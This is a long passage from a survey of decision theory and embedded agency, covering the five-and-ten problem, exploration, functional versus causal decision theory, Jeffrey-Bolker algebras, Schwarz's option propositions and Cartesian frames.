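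The same freedom allows much worse beliefs. Both agents in this table satisfy the constraint:

| | Sensible agent | Foolish agent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of taking the ten | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of getting \$10, given that it takes the ten | 1 | 0 |
| Probability of getting nothing, given that it takes the ten | 0 | 1 |
| Value of the ten | 10 | 0 |
| Value of the five | 5 | 5 |
| What it does | takes the ten | takes the five |

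The foolish agent is right about what it will do, and nothing that happens will show it that it was wrong about the ten. The sensible agent, by contrast, has a false belief about itself, which it will have to give up when it takes the ten. Primitive conditional probabilities make good advice possible without guaranteeing it. This is Demski and Garrabrant's best answer to Schwarz, because they want to know where *reasonable* expectations about untaken acts come from, and a value can be well defined without being reasonable.

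Primitive conditional probabilities also don't help if logic rules out the act. Any proposition must have probability 1 given itself, but a contradiction must have probability 0 given anything, so probabilities conditional on a contradiction can't be defined. If the agent's program and input entail that it takes the five, and the agent is logically omniscient, then "this program returns 10" is a contradiction for it. Demski and Garrabrant have this case in mind when they ask for *counterlogicals*, ways of reasoning about what would follow if something logically impossible were true. Schwarz's reply works for an agent that is certain of its act because it knows its own habits, but not for one that has deduced its act from its code.

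Not all philosophers accept the proposal, even for ordinary propositions. Easwaran presents it as one side of a debate in the survey *Conditional Probabilities*. Myrvold (2013) concludes in *You Can't Always Get What You Want* that probabilities conditional on zero-probability propositions are mostly "more trouble than they are worth".

### A little doubt

A simpler answer is that no sensible agent is completely certain what it will do. Even a machine that knows its code perfectly may be unsure of the hardware it runs on. Demski and Garrabrant reply that a little doubt often doesn't prevent spurious proofs. An agent that is 95 percent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still be misled by a spurious proof when it reasons about that case. And even if doubt gives every act a defined value, the value may be absurd.

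They imagine an agent that nearly always takes the left-hand path. A cosmic ray could damage its circuits and make it go right, but the agent would then be insane, which would have many other bad consequences. If the agent goes left *because* going right would mean it was insane, its reasoning has gone wrong.

Yudkowsky and Soares attach numbers to a similar case. Eve can again take \$1 or \$100, but there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, and she would then need a \$1,000 check-up. Suppose she is sure that she will take the \$1 unless a ray strikes. Taking the \$100 would then mean that a ray had struck and that she would lose \$900 overall, so she takes the \$1. Her belief is accurate, because she takes the \$100 only when a ray strikes. If she had started out sure that she would take the \$100 unless a ray struck, she would have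 valued the \$1 at −\$999 by the same reasoning and taken the \$100, the better option.

Eve needs only a little more doubt about refusing the \$100 to escape the trap. Suppose the chance of a ray is one in a million, and she thinks the chance that she will take the \$100 in her right mind is ten in a million. If she took it, the probability that a ray had struck would be only 1/11. The \$100 would be worth about \$9 to her after allowing for the check-up, so she would take it. The trap therefore catches an evidential agent only if it is nearly as sure that it will refuse the money as it is that no ray will strike. A defender of the evidential rule can say that an agent shouldn't be so sure while it is still deliberating. That is a reasonable requirement on the agent's beliefs about itself, but it isn't part of the evidential rule.

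The causal rule gives the right answer without that requirement. A causal agent puts the chance of a ray at one in a million whichever bill it considers, so it takes the \$100.

### A little exploration

Doubt alone doesn't give an agent any experience of the acts it avoids. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, a post by Garrabrant, shows how a mistake about such an act can last forever without any help from Löb's theorem. A *logical inductor* assigns probabilities to mathematical claims by running a market in which traders bet on them. Suppose one trader has most of the money and bets that the agent will get nothing if it takes the ten. The agent uses the market's prices, so it takes the five. The bet was conditional on the ten, so it is now void. The trader loses nothing and can make the same bet the next time. (In a case this simple the market could learn the payoffs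 by proof, but in harder cases no proof may be available.)

The obvious fix is to make the agent take the ten occasionally. *Epsilon-exploration* does this by making the agent take each act with some small probability, usually written ε, whatever it thinks of the act. The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, or it could treat those occasions as special and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent could explore whenever it is too sure of what it will do. With exploration, the agent in Garrabrant's example learns to take the ten nearly every time.

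Exploration can be dangerous, since some acts are disastrous even if tried only once. It also shows the agent only what happens when it acts unpredictably. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants someone who wouldn't steal. If the agent steals through random exploration, it may benefit, because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen the theft. An agent that learned from this to steal as a policy wouldn't get the job.

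The robot could run into the same difficulty. Suppose it nearly always takes the long road but tries the short one at random about once in a hundred mornings. The manager can read its program but can't foresee the random choices, so he sets the sluice for a robot that takes the long road. On the mornings when the robot tries the short road, it finds it flooded only one time in ten, and the road is worth 9 to it on average. It concludes that the short road is better and starts taking it regularly. The manager reads the new program and resets the sluice, which raises the probability of a flood to 0.6 and lowers the short road's average value to 4.

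What this proves depends on which decision rule we favour. The short road has a causal value of 9 for a robot that is sure it will take the long road, and 4 for one that is sure it will take the short road. In the comments on *Decision Theory*, Garrabrant himself says that a true source of randomness lets an agent carry out causal decision theory. A causal decision theorist can therefore say that exploration measures the right thing, and that the robot's trouble is the instability described earlier. Only someone who thinks the robot should count its own predictability when it evaluates a road will say that exploration measures the wrong thing.

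### Does the causal theorist imagine something impossible?

Yudkowsky and Soares think that the robot should count its own predictability, and they also accuse causal decision theory of a deeper mistake. A two-boxer who says that one-boxing would have left the agent \$1,000 poorer is asking us to imagine a different act while "holding fixed the behavior of the agent's decision function". They compare this to imagining that a working calculator, when adding 6288 and 1048, displays 3159 although the sum is still 7336.

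Under their own theory, *functional decision theory*, an agent chooses as though it were choosing the output of the mathematical function that its decision procedure computes. Anything else that depends on the same function changes along with the act. If the robot supposes that its function returns "short", it also supposes that the manager read a program that returns "short". The probability of a flood is then 0.6, and the robot takes the long road. But the agent doesn't simply go by what its act is evidence of. In the cosmic-ray case, Eve takes the \$100 because the output of her function has no influence on cosmic rays.

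Schwarz denies that causal theorists have to imagine any such thing. When we consider what would happen if you took one box, he says, we consider a situation in which your decision function returns "one box" and the prediction stays the same. The predictor may be wrong in that situation, but predictors can make mistakes. He adds that Lewis's, Joyce's and Skyrms's versions of causal decision theory certainly don't use impossible suppositions to evaluate ordinary options, and that Pearl's plausibly doesn't either.

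Part of this dispute comes from an ambiguity in "the agent's decision function". The phrase can mean whichever function the robot happens to run. The robot could have run a different one, so a causal theorist can suppose that it did, and that the manager's forecast was wrong, without supposing anything impossible. The phrase can also mean one particular function, whose output for a given input is a matter of logic. A robot that is certain it runs this function, and knows what the function returns, has to give up some belief before it can suppose that it acts otherwise, as in the cases about determinism. Schwarz is right that causal decision theory doesn't *require* impossible suppositions. The remaining complaint is that the causal theorist allows suppositions in which the forecast doesn't match the act, which is the old disagreement about Newcomb's problem.

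Schwarz then turns the charge against functional decision theory, which requires the agent to suppose that a mathematical function returns something it doesn't return. He knows of no good model for supposing the impossible. When mathematicians suppose something false to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if the function returned "two boxes", the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. This is the five-and-ten problem again, in which a false condition supports any conclusion.

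Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning, and call this their theory's main drawback. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an open conjecture were false, even though it may be necessarily true. But an agent that has worked out its own output knows it is supposing something impossible, while the mathematicians don't. Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose that it is the *kind* of agent that takes one box, which is an ordinary possibility. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar idea, in which the agent imagines running a different function, but object that it would also have to imagine every predictor of its real function changing to match, which brings back the original difficulty.

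They also concede that both theories have agents imagine things that never happen. Causal agents imagine proving good predictors wrong, and functional agents imagine having seen something different from what they saw. Their argument for functional decision theory therefore rests on which agents end up better off, which Schwarz thinks depends on how one measures success.

### The hole in the problem

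People have no trouble with the five-and-ten problem. Someone who knows they will take the ten might have absurd ideas about the alternative, such as "I'd have to be blind to take the five", but this does no harm because they take the ten anyway. Demski and Garrabrant worry about a formal agent that knows it will take the five and has absurd ideas about the ten.

We can also easily say what the agent *should* conclude about the ten. Demski and Garrabrant think this is because we look at the problem from outside. We wrote down the universe first and then supplied an agent, and when that agent did badly we could try another. That requires having already divided the world into an agent and everything else, with a hole where the agent goes. They consider this division "most of the work", and the agent can't make it by observation, because it never sees how the world would respond to acts it doesn't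 take.

They ask whether this means there are no correct answers about untaken acts, only ways of setting up problems. They don't think that would settle the matter, because we would still need to explain what intelligent agents do when they make decisions in the real world.

A philosopher can accept much of this. Jeffrey's theory doesn't list the propositions an agent can make true, so whoever applies it has to supply the list, and whoever applies Savage's theory has to choose the states. But listing the options is different from knowing what they would lead to. An agent with the right list can still have the foolish agent's beliefs about the ten. Decision theorists have mostly taken such beliefs as given, and left the question of which ones are reasonable to theories of evidence and causation.

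In the comments on *Decision Theory*, Demski agreed that an agent could solve the five-and-ten problem by drawing an agent boundary, which means thinking only about its environment and ignoring what it knows about its own code. Another reader said that people seem to do this when they deliberate, by selectively ignoring facts about themselves. Demski agreed and said the problem is to formalize this in a way that reliably gives good results.

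The description isn't hard to find for the five-and-ten problem. The agent has to ignore whatever it knows about which bill it will take, and keep what it knows about the universe's code. Newcomb's problem is harder because the world contains several parts that roughly resemble the agent. Demski and Garrabrant observe that an agent might think it controls only its own act or those of its copies too, depending on where it draws the boundary around itself. For the robot, the boundary determines whether last night's forecast changes with its choice, and so whether the short road is worth 4 or 7.

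## 2020 to 2025: agent-foundations researchers turn to Jeffrey's framework

Two years after *Embedded Agents*, Demski, one of the two researchers who had made the charge, took up part of the philosophers' reply. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski 2020) recommended Jeffrey and Bolker's framework to other researchers in agent foundations. Demski later said the post mostly passed on insights Jeffrey had several decades earlier.

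### Utility without complete worlds

Demski argues against a view he calls *reductive utility*. In this view, an agent's beliefs are about complete physical configurations of the universe, and its utility function gives each configuration a number that a computer could calculate to any desired precision. A robot built this way would have to work out the value of a quick trip from the positions of particles. Demski doesn't recall seeing anyone defend the whole view in writing, but he thinks many people assume a good part of it.

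He would rather start from the agent and the things it can think about. Jeffrey and Bolker need only a collection of events that the agent can combine with "and", "or" and "not". We have been treating these events as sets of possible worlds, but the mathematics works without worlds. A world would be an event specific enough to settle everything, and Bolker's axioms rule out such events. The agent attaches its expectations directly to events and must keep them consistent when it divides an event into parts.

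For example, the robot gives "I go short and the short road is flooded" a probability of 0.24 and a desirability of 0. If it then notices that the water could be shallow or deep, it might give the shallow case a probability of 0.06 and a desirability of 3, and the deep case a probability of 0.18 and a desirability of −1. Weighted by probability, these desirabilities average to 0, so the short road is still worth 4. The robot can divide the event again if it starts to care about mud, and it never needs a complete description of anything.

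Demski's main example is about procrastination. You get 10 if you press a button, on whatever day you like, and −10 if you never press it. To calculate the utility of a complete history, a program has to search for the day of the press, and if there isn't one it searches forever. This utility function is therefore uncomputable, and the reductive picture excludes it. But an agent can have an expectation about the button without inspecting a complete history. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.1 to never pressing, and spreads the other 0.9 over the days, with half of it on the first day, half of the remainder on the second, and so on. Its expected utility starts at 8. After three days without a press it is about 0.6, and after four it is −2.8. Each of these numbers is easy to calculate. (The agent would in fact press at once, since that is worth 10.)

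A reviewer of the post objected that this depends on a convenient choice of probabilities. Suppose someone picks a computer program by tossing coins and presses the button on day $n$ if the program halts after $n$ steps. A computer can simulate this day by day, but it can't calculate the probability that the person ever presses the button, because that is the probability that a random program halts. So attaching utility to events doesn't guarantee that an agent can compute that utility. The reviewer also complained that Demski hadn't specified a language for the propositions or explained how observations should change their desirability.

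Demski's own position relies less on Bolker's axioms than on logical induction, the betting market for mathematical claims. Such an agent may revise its expectations however it likes, as long as nobody can too easily exploit them by betting against it. Meeting this condition doesn't make its behaviour sensible. If delay brings some benefit, the agent may put off pressing the button forever while believing, without contradiction, that it will press it one day.

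The post is mainly relevant to reading (d), the claim that the agent is larger than its world. Demski and Garrabrant had said that an embedded agent must use models that fit inside the world they describe. An agent that evaluates events can stop at whatever level of detail its resources allow.

### Richness and austerity

In February 2025 Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein brought the agent's own acts into the comparison. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* proposes two tests for a framework, as one way to make some of the requirements of embedded agency precise. The *richness* test requires a framework to include every proposition the agent can entertain, even those about the agent itself. The *austerity* test requires it to include only what the agent thinks is genuinely possible. The naturalism is "subjective" because both tests refer to the agent's view of the world, which may be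 wrong.

Savage's framework fails richness because it assigns no probabilities to acts, which Herrmann and his co-authors call very dualistic. It fails austerity because the agent must rank impossible acts, such as one that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. Jeffrey and Bolker's framework passes both tests. Its algebra can contain "I will pick up the pen" and even "I will have such-and-such a credence tomorrow", and it can leave out the impossible acts.

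Another advantage they mention is that the desirability of a proposition doesn't depend on how the modeller divides it up. Savage's formula valued the robot's short road at 7 with one set of states and 4 with another. Jeffrey's formula gives 4 whether the robot divides the possibilities by the weather, by the kind of program it has, or by both.

The two tests give these results for the robot:

| | Savage | Jeffrey and Bolker |
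|---|---|---|
| "I take the short road" | an act, with no probability | a proposition with probability 0.4 |
| "I am 40 percent confident that I will go short" | an event only if no act of the robot's settles it | a proposition like any other |
| Getting stuck if the road is dry, and a quick trip if it is flooded | the robot must rank it | left out |
| Going short, when the robot is certain it will go long | still an act with a value | left out |

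The last row shows a drawback of an austere framework, which drops any proposition with probability 0 from the algebra. A robot that is certain it will take the long road therefore can't evaluate "I take the short road". In the five-and-ten problem, the agent's value for taking the ten was undefined, whereas an austere framework would leave out the proposition that it takes the ten. The framework therefore suits only a robot that gives each road a nonzero probability, which Rabinowicz's weak thesis also requires. In Savage's framework, the robot can still compare both roads however certain it is of its choice, because acts don't have to be possible.

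Mongin and Baccelli (2020) had already counted this against Jeffrey. In *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, they call the exclusion of events with probability zero "unpalatable" because such events matter in game theory and in decisions that unfold over time. A chess player, for instance, may want a plan for a move she is sure her opponent won't make. The exclusion is useful for describing how the world looks to the agent, but it is a defect if we want the agent to prepare for what it has ruled out.

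Richness doesn't refute Spohn and Levi either. It requires a model to include "I will go short" if the robot can form that thought. Spohn and Levi could agree that the robot can form it and still say it has no use in the model of this one choice. Someone who wants act credences in that model needs a further argument, such as Joyce's point that the causal rule should use all the robot's evidence about the flood.

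### What readers objected

One reader of the 2025 post remarked that austerity has a strange relationship with counterfactuals. If a model leaves out whatever the agent is sure won't happen, an agent that has decided to go left can't ask what would have happened if it had gone right. The reply from the authors' side was that this is a feature. Suppose you repeatedly choose between two rooms, one containing $100 and the other empty, and learn afterwards what was in both. If this round's contents help predict the next round's, "I should have gone into room B" may be a lesson for the next round rather than a claim about a different past.

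The reply conceded that not every counterfactual can be handled this way, and the robot is a hard case. Suppose it takes the long road and then learns that the short road was dry. This doesn't show that it should go short tomorrow, because the manager may have left the short road dry only because he expected the robot to go long. Another reader raised a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, and suspected that an austere agent would get no more than $1,000 the first time and then learn to change its decision theory, which doesn't help if there is only one round.

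The same reply granted that some versions of causal decision theory would conflict with a strong form of austerity. Suppose the robot is certain that its program settles which road it takes. Strong austerity then excludes the case in which a cautious program takes the short road. As we saw, excluding that case lowers the causal value of the short road from 7 to 4, which is its evidential value. Richness and austerity are supposed to test frameworks while leaving the choice of decision rule open, but strong austerity favors one rule over another whenever the agent thinks something has already settled its choice. A causal theorist can avoid this by applying austerity only to what the agent ranks and letting the agent suppose other cases as well.

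A third objection was about the word "today". You take part in a seven-day experiment. Each morning you choose between two envelopes, one of which contains $100, and then forget your choice. On the first day the money is in a random envelope. On every later day it is in the envelope you didn't pick the day before. You have no way to randomise, so you will presumably pick the same envelope every day. What is your credence that the money is in envelope 1 today?

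If you say one half and pick envelope 1, you will be wrong about the odds, since the money is always in envelope 2 from the second day on. If you conclude that it is probably in envelope 2 and pick that, the money will have been in envelope 1. The reader inferred that no credence works. "The money is in envelope 1 today" can be true on one day of the experiment and false on the next, so in the reader's view it isn't an event and has no probability.

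One answer was that richness only requires the model to include the credences an agent has. It doesn't restrict which credences she should have or how accurate they should be. Herrmann, a decision theorist at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, added that a modeller first has to give "today" a precise meaning, for example by using worlds with a marked time and place. He accepted that in some cases there may be no stable credence to find, and that this might be a reason to model credences differently. The reader replied that using worlds with a marked time and place was a mistake too.

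Much of the instability in this example comes from leaving out your credence about which envelope you will pick. If each of the seven days is equally likely to be today, the probability that the money is in envelope 1 today is 1/14 given that you pick envelope 1 every day, and 13/14 given that you pick envelope 2 every day. Both figures stay right whichever envelope you choose. Only the overall probability changes, because it depends on how likely you are to pick each envelope, just as the robot's overall probability of a flood depends on $p$. An evidential agent would see that either policy is worth $50 over the week and pick one. A causal agent would still keep switching to whichever envelope seemed more likely to hold the money, and the dispute about what "today" means would remain.

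Herrmann and his co-authors don't claim to have solved every problem of embedded agency. They add in a footnote that Herrmann thinks the framework needs something more to represent how an agent comes to see itself as having control over anything. This is the same problem as the missing list of options, since "the short road is dry" passes the two tests as easily as "I take the long road" does.

### Agents still working out their options

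Nine months later, London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, used the framework to study agents that don't yet know their options in detail. In their example, an arborist and a baker want the same rare orange, and each sees two options, sharing it or fighting over it. When they think harder about sharing, they find that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. Dividing it that way is therefore better for both than they had expected sharing to be.

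In the model, an agent *refines* an act $A$ by dividing it into two more specific acts, "$A$ and $B_1$" and "$A$ and $B_2$". It doesn't know in advance what values $u_1$ and $u_2$ it will give them. London and Mohseni assume that its present value for $A$ equals the value it expects to give $A$ after thinking:

$$U_0(A) = E\big[\,q\,u_1 + (1-q)\,u_2\,\big]$$

Here $q$ is the probability, after refinement, that the agent does $A$ in the first way, given that it does $A$. To get $q$, we divide the act credence for the first way by the sum of the act credences for both ways.

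Suppose the robot's long road, worth 6, can go over a bridge or through a village. The robot's credence of 0.6 in going long divides into 0.45 for the bridge and 0.15 for the village, so $q$ is 0.75. If the bridge is worth 7 and the village 3, the average is still 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 3 = 6, but now the robot can choose the bridge and get 7. London and Mohseni prove that refining the best available act has a positive expected gain if refinement costs nothing and the agent thinks the two ways of doing the act may differ in value. If each refinement has a fixed cost and the expected gains shrink towards zero, the agent should keep refining until the next expected gain is smaller than the cost. With expected gains of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 and a cost of 0.3, the robot should refine twice and then choose.

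Contrary to what Spohn had argued, act credences play a part in choice here, because the value of an act described in outline depends on how the agent would probably carry it out. A defender of the ban might answer that before refinement, the 0.75 is a prediction about how the robot will later fill in a plan, and Levi allows predictions about later choices. After refinement, the bridge and the village are both present options, and the robot picks the better one without using the 0.75. If it had been certain from the start that it would find and take the better route, it would have valued the long road at 7 and gained nothing by refining.

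London and Mohseni call act credences essential for representing an agent's uncertainty about its finer options. But they suspect that similar theorems hold in Savage's framework, so their results are stronger evidence that act credences are convenient here than that they are necessary. Jeffrey's algebra doesn't identify which propositions are acts, so London and Mohseni add a list of them by hand. Their description of a decision consists of the algebra, the probabilities, the utilities and this list. The list may be finite even if the algebra isn't, because the agent's control has limited precision. Herrmann's footnote left open how the agent arrives at such a list.

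### An infinite algebra for a small agent

Bolker's theorem requires an algebra that is both atomless and *complete*, meaning that any set of propositions in it, even an infinite one, has a disjunction and a conjunction in it. No agent smaller than its world could store such an algebra. In London and Mohseni's model, the full algebra belongs to an imaginary unbounded agent that has already considered every refinement. The bounded agent has a small part of it and a separate probability distribution over what further thought might reveal. This is a reasonable way to study a small agent, but it returns the theorist to a viewpoint from which everything is visible, and Demski had liked the framework because it could do without one.

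A reader of the 2025 post asked whether Jeffrey and Bolker's conditions are stronger than Savage's, since the agent has to rank a much more structured set of objects. Mongin and Baccelli had made a similar complaint. They say that a complete, atomless algebra is essentially a single mathematical object, which limits where Bolker's theorem applies. Theorists have proved versions for finite algebras, but these don't determine the agent's probabilities as tightly. Savage also needs infinitely many states, but economists have derived his formula for finite sets of states. Bolker's theorem, however, has had few successors.

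The robot's four-row table shows the problem with finite algebras. Its rows combine into 15 propositions, not counting the contradiction. If we change the probability of "short and flooded" from 0.24 to 0.241 and that of "short and dry" from 0.16 to 0.159, and keep the desirabilities of the four rows fixed, the robot's ranking of all 15 propositions stays the same. An observer who knew only the ranking couldn't tell which probabilities the robot had, even apart from the leeway that Bolker's theorem allows.

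But this is a difficulty for the observer. Another reader suggested skipping Bolker's theorem and taking Jeffrey's averaging formula as an axiom, along with the usual laws of probability. A robot whose engineers gave it probabilities and desirabilities can apply the formula to four rows and doesn't need infinitely many. For agents that do start from preferences, the encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* reports that most decision theorists adopt a weaker requirement from Jeffrey, which allows gaps in an agent's preferences as long as they can be filled without breaking the rules of rationality. So the robot can rank the few propositions it has thought about and ignore the rest.

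That spares the robot most of the memory it would otherwise need, but less of the logical reasoning. If events needn't be sets of possible worlds, the algebra can contain "my program returns 'short'" with a probability of 0.4, even if a long enough calculation would refute it. Bolker's axioms require only that the robot handle "and", "or" and "not" correctly. They don't include a rule for revising the 0.4 as the robot works through its own code, learning by calculation rather than observation. Demski turned to logical induction for that part of the theory.

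## 2021 to 2025: keeping the boundary as a way of describing the world

London and Mohseni added a list of acts to Jeffrey's algebra by hand, and Herrmann and his co-authors left open how an agent comes to see anything as under its control. Two other proposals address this gap. Both keep a boundary between an agent's choices and everything else but deny that it is a fact about what agents are. Wolfgang Schwarz places the boundary in the agent's own reasoning, while Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues let whoever is describing the situation draw it.

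### Which propositions are options?

In *Objects of Choice* (*Mind*, 2021), Schwarz asks which propositions an agent should compare when it chooses. A textbook can list them, but a theory of how real agents choose needs a general answer, because two agents with the same beliefs and desires may act differently if they have different options.

Schwarz starts with what an agent can do. Which way a hiker turns at a junction depends on what the hiker believes and desires, while someone who falls out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever they want. Schwarz counts a decision as available if some change in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to it, and he says an agent can make a proposition true if some available decision would make it true. A choice in this sense can still be caused and predictable. A robot whose program settles which road it takes has a choice, as long as other goals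 or beliefs would have sent it the other way.

Schwarz then proposes three conditions on options:

- **Ability:** a proposition is an option only if the agent can make it true.
- **Cover:** for anything the agent can make true, there is an option that would make it true if the agent chose it.
- **Maximality:** a proposition is an option only if no other option entails it.

Without Ability, decision theory might recommend that the hiker fly into the sky. Without Cover, a modeller could leave out the left-hand path. Without Maximality, "raise a hand" could count as a third option alongside raising the left hand and raising the right.

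These conditions still allow descriptions that contain too much information. In Schwarz's berry example, suppose a berry is equally likely to be a blueberry, worth 1 to you, or a poisonous tutsan berry, worth −100. Eating nothing is worth 0. If the berry is in fact a blueberry, you can make "I eat a blueberry" true. Supposing this proposition true rules out the poison, so its expected utility is 1, and if it were an option, you should eat the berry. You should instead use the expected utility of "I eat a berry from this bush", which is −49.5. Similarly, if the robot's short road happens to be dry, "I take the short road while it is dry" passes the Ability condition and is worth 10.

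So an option must leave out facts the agent is unsure of. Schwarz considers requiring that the agent could become certain of an option just by deciding on it. This excludes "I eat a blueberry". It also rightly excludes it when you have one berry of each kind and can't tell them apart, because although you know you can eat the blueberry, no decision would make you certain that you were eating it.

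Hardly any ordinary act meets this requirement. You can't be certain, for example, that your arm muscles still work. "I raise my arms" implies that they do, so if it were an option, it might look better than keeping still simply because it would be good news about your health. But hoping that you aren't paralysed is no reason to raise your arms.

Vaguer descriptions don't solve the problem, because options also have to differ from one another. Schwarz borrows Jeffrey's 1968 example of a marksman who adjusts his posture to the wind and the quality of his rifle. The marksman is choosing among thousands of slightly different joint positions, and Cover requires an option for each. He couldn't describe these positions, let alone become certain of one by deciding on it.

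Some philosophers say our options are tryings or decisions, which seem safer than movements. Schwarz thinks this is nearly right. But "I decide to shoot at the target" fits all the marksman's positions equally well, and people can be unsure what they have decided or whether they have the willpower to make a particular decision.

Jeffrey also suggested that choosing can mean giving new probabilities to several propositions without making any of them certain. A robot on a slippery floor might choose an option that gives probability 0.8 to moving left and 0.2 to staying put. If it learns that the floor is more slippery than it thought, these probabilities may change to 0.5 each. Schwarz objects that Jeffrey's model doesn't explain how the robot could work out the new numbers.

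### Options that describe nothing

Schwarz's solution adds new elements to the agent's probability function. A *control state* $X$ is a state inside the agent, such as an electrical signal to a motor, that sets off a piece of behaviour. For each control state, Schwarz adds an element $X^*$, which he calls an *option proposition*. The agent deliberates about these elements and becomes certain of the one it selects, and a reliable mechanism then produces the matching control state. $X^*$ describes nothing, neither an action ("I go left") nor a physical event ("current flows down this wire"), and it is logically independent of every ordinary proposition.

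The robot at the junction needs two option propositions, $S^*$ for the short road and $L^*$ for the long one. Each of its four earlier possibilities, such as "I go short and the road is flooded", can occur with either, which makes eight combinations. None is a contradiction; $S^*$ together with "I go long", for example, would be a steering failure.

The link between an option proposition and a road is probabilistic, and the robot can learn the probability from experience. Suppose choosing $S^*$ puts it on the short road nine times in ten, and otherwise its wheels slip and it ends up on the long one. The short road has a causal value of 7 and the long road 6, so $S^*$ is worth 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 6 = 6.9. If rain makes slipping more likely, the robot lowers the 0.9 and keeps the same options.

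The robot can now become certain of its choice without becoming certain of anything about the world, and the marksman can have as many options as he has control states. Schwarz says that ordinary descriptions such as "eat a berry from this bush" usually do no harm in practice, because the possibilities they leave out would rarely change the recommendation.

Schwarz uses Jeffrey's framework and begins with Jeffrey's remark that an agent's acts are part of nature, but he concludes that this is "not quite right" as an account of choice. In his example, a robot's trip down the short road is an ordinary event, but what the robot deliberates about is not an ordinary way the world might be. He suggests this may explain why people think they must treat their own choices as interventions.

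Option propositions don't by themselves protect an agent that has predicted its own act. Suppose the robot has worked out from its code that it will take the long road, so "I go short" has probability 0. If $S^*$ has a positive probability, the probability of going short given $S^*$ must also be 0, so the robot will conclude that its steering will fail if $S^*$ is true. To avoid this, it has to form its beliefs about its options without using what it knows about its code. Demski said much the same about the five-and-ten problem.

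### A false but useful picture

When *Objects of Choice* came out, a reader of Schwarz's blog post *Newly published* suggested that the model might account for the traditional problem of free will. People feel they have a power to choose but find it hard to fit this power into a naturalistic view of the world. Schwarz was intrigued but unsure. He returned to the subject in *The Mystery of Agency*, a 2024 talk that he lists as forthcoming in 2026 in the Oxford University Press volume *The Epistemology of Ability*.

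The paper argues that our ordinary thinking about choice contains a strange picture of agents. Part of its evidence is an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin condition. Drug A would relieve the symptoms. One of drugs B and C would cure the patient and the other would kill him. Jill doesn't know which is which, so she should give him drug A.

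Schwarz then imagines that someone has secretly thrown away drug A and put drug C in its packaging. Jill can't give drug A any more, so it seems wrong to say that she should. It seems better to say that she should give whatever is in the package. But the package might be empty, or she might be about to have a seizure. If we take all such possibilities seriously, we end up saying that she should perform some special act of "willing", which she can be sure is available.

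Schwarz also points out that when we evaluate a choice, we consider what it would lead to and ignore what would have led to it, as if it had no causes. Jack can take a bus to town for £2 or hire a limousine for £2,000. He would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but nobody would tell him to hire it on the grounds that he would then be rich.

This causes a problem in the case of Jocasta, an agent who believes that the universe obeys certain deterministic laws. Someone asks her whether it does. She wants only to tell the truth, so she answers "yes", which is obviously the right choice. But what would have happened if she had answered "no"?

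On David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, if Jocasta had answered "no", the past would have been almost the same and the laws would have been broken. "No" would then have been true as well, so "yes" was no better. If she is only 90 percent sure of the laws, "yes" is worse, because it has a 0.9 chance of being true, whereas "no" would almost certainly have been true whether or not the laws actually hold.

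Other philosophers say that if Jocasta had said "no", the laws would have been the same and the whole past would have been different. On that view, the same problem arises if someone asks her about a past event that would have been different. The two questions work like the earlier bets on the laws and the past, except that the prize is a true answer. Holding both the laws and the past fixed would again leave her only one possible answer.

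In the resulting picture, an agent's choices enter the physical world from outside and are neither determined nor random. The agent also always knows which choices are available. Schwarz says this looks "crazy". Jack's bank balance and his wish not to go bankrupt explain his choice perfectly well. If every choice were an uncaused intervention, a rational agent would also have to deny determinism whatever the evidence.

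To explain why we might think this way, Schwarz asks how we would design a robot. We might program it to activate the red wire, which normally raises its left arm, whenever raising that arm would be useful. But if a wall is in the way, the same signal presses the arm against the wall, which may be helpful or harmful. A better design gives the robot primitive *motor commands* $X_1, X_2, \dots$, which play the role of option propositions. The robot activates the red wire when it selects $X_2$, and its database records what tends to follow $X_2$ in various conditions. It can learn this by trying commands at random early on.

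The database need not record what would have caused the robot to select $X_2$. Schwarz thinks it is better to leave this out, since the robot might otherwise select a command merely because it preferred the past that went with it. The robot may also assume that all its commands are available. It will then think of its choices as known with certainty and as coming from outside the causal order. This is false, since its decision module just sends a signal down a wire and updates a database. Schwarz suspects that evolution has designed us in roughly the same way.

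He doesn't know whether any other picture would be both workable and correct. He suspects that a correct one would have to represent agents as physical systems and would be much harder to use. He wonders how we could use it in our own deliberation at all. "Perhaps the best we can do is to play along with the fiction," he writes, even if cases like Jocasta's still confuse us.

Playing along doesn't remove the contradictions that Solomon found in causal decision theory. Selecting $S^*$ is logically compatible with any program and any laws, but *going down the short road* still contradicts a program that settles on the long one. The robot avoids the problem only because its database isn't that detailed.

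### Frames in place of a fixed boundary

Garrabrant and Demski had criticized dualistic models in 2018. Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) keeps the division between agent and environment but treats it as "a particular way of conceptually carving up the world", not as a basic feature of it. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) presents part of the theory to philosophers.

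A *Cartesian frame* over a set of possible worlds $W$ consists of a set $A$ of options for the agent, a set $E$ of options for the environment, and a function that gives a world for every pair:

$$C = (A, E, \cdot), \qquad \cdot : A \times E \to W$$

We can write a frame as a table, with the agent's options as rows, the environment's options as columns and a world in each cell. It looks like one of Savage's tables, but the modeller chooses which rows to include, and nobody has to rank every possible way of filling in a row. A frame has no probabilities or utilities, and many frames can describe the same set of worlds. Swapping the rows and columns also gives a frame, in which the former environment is the agent, so the mathematics doesn't identify either side as the one that thinks or chooses.

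Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, the slides for a talk, defines what an agent can do in a frame. The agent can *ensure* a set of worlds $S$ if some row lies entirely within $S$:

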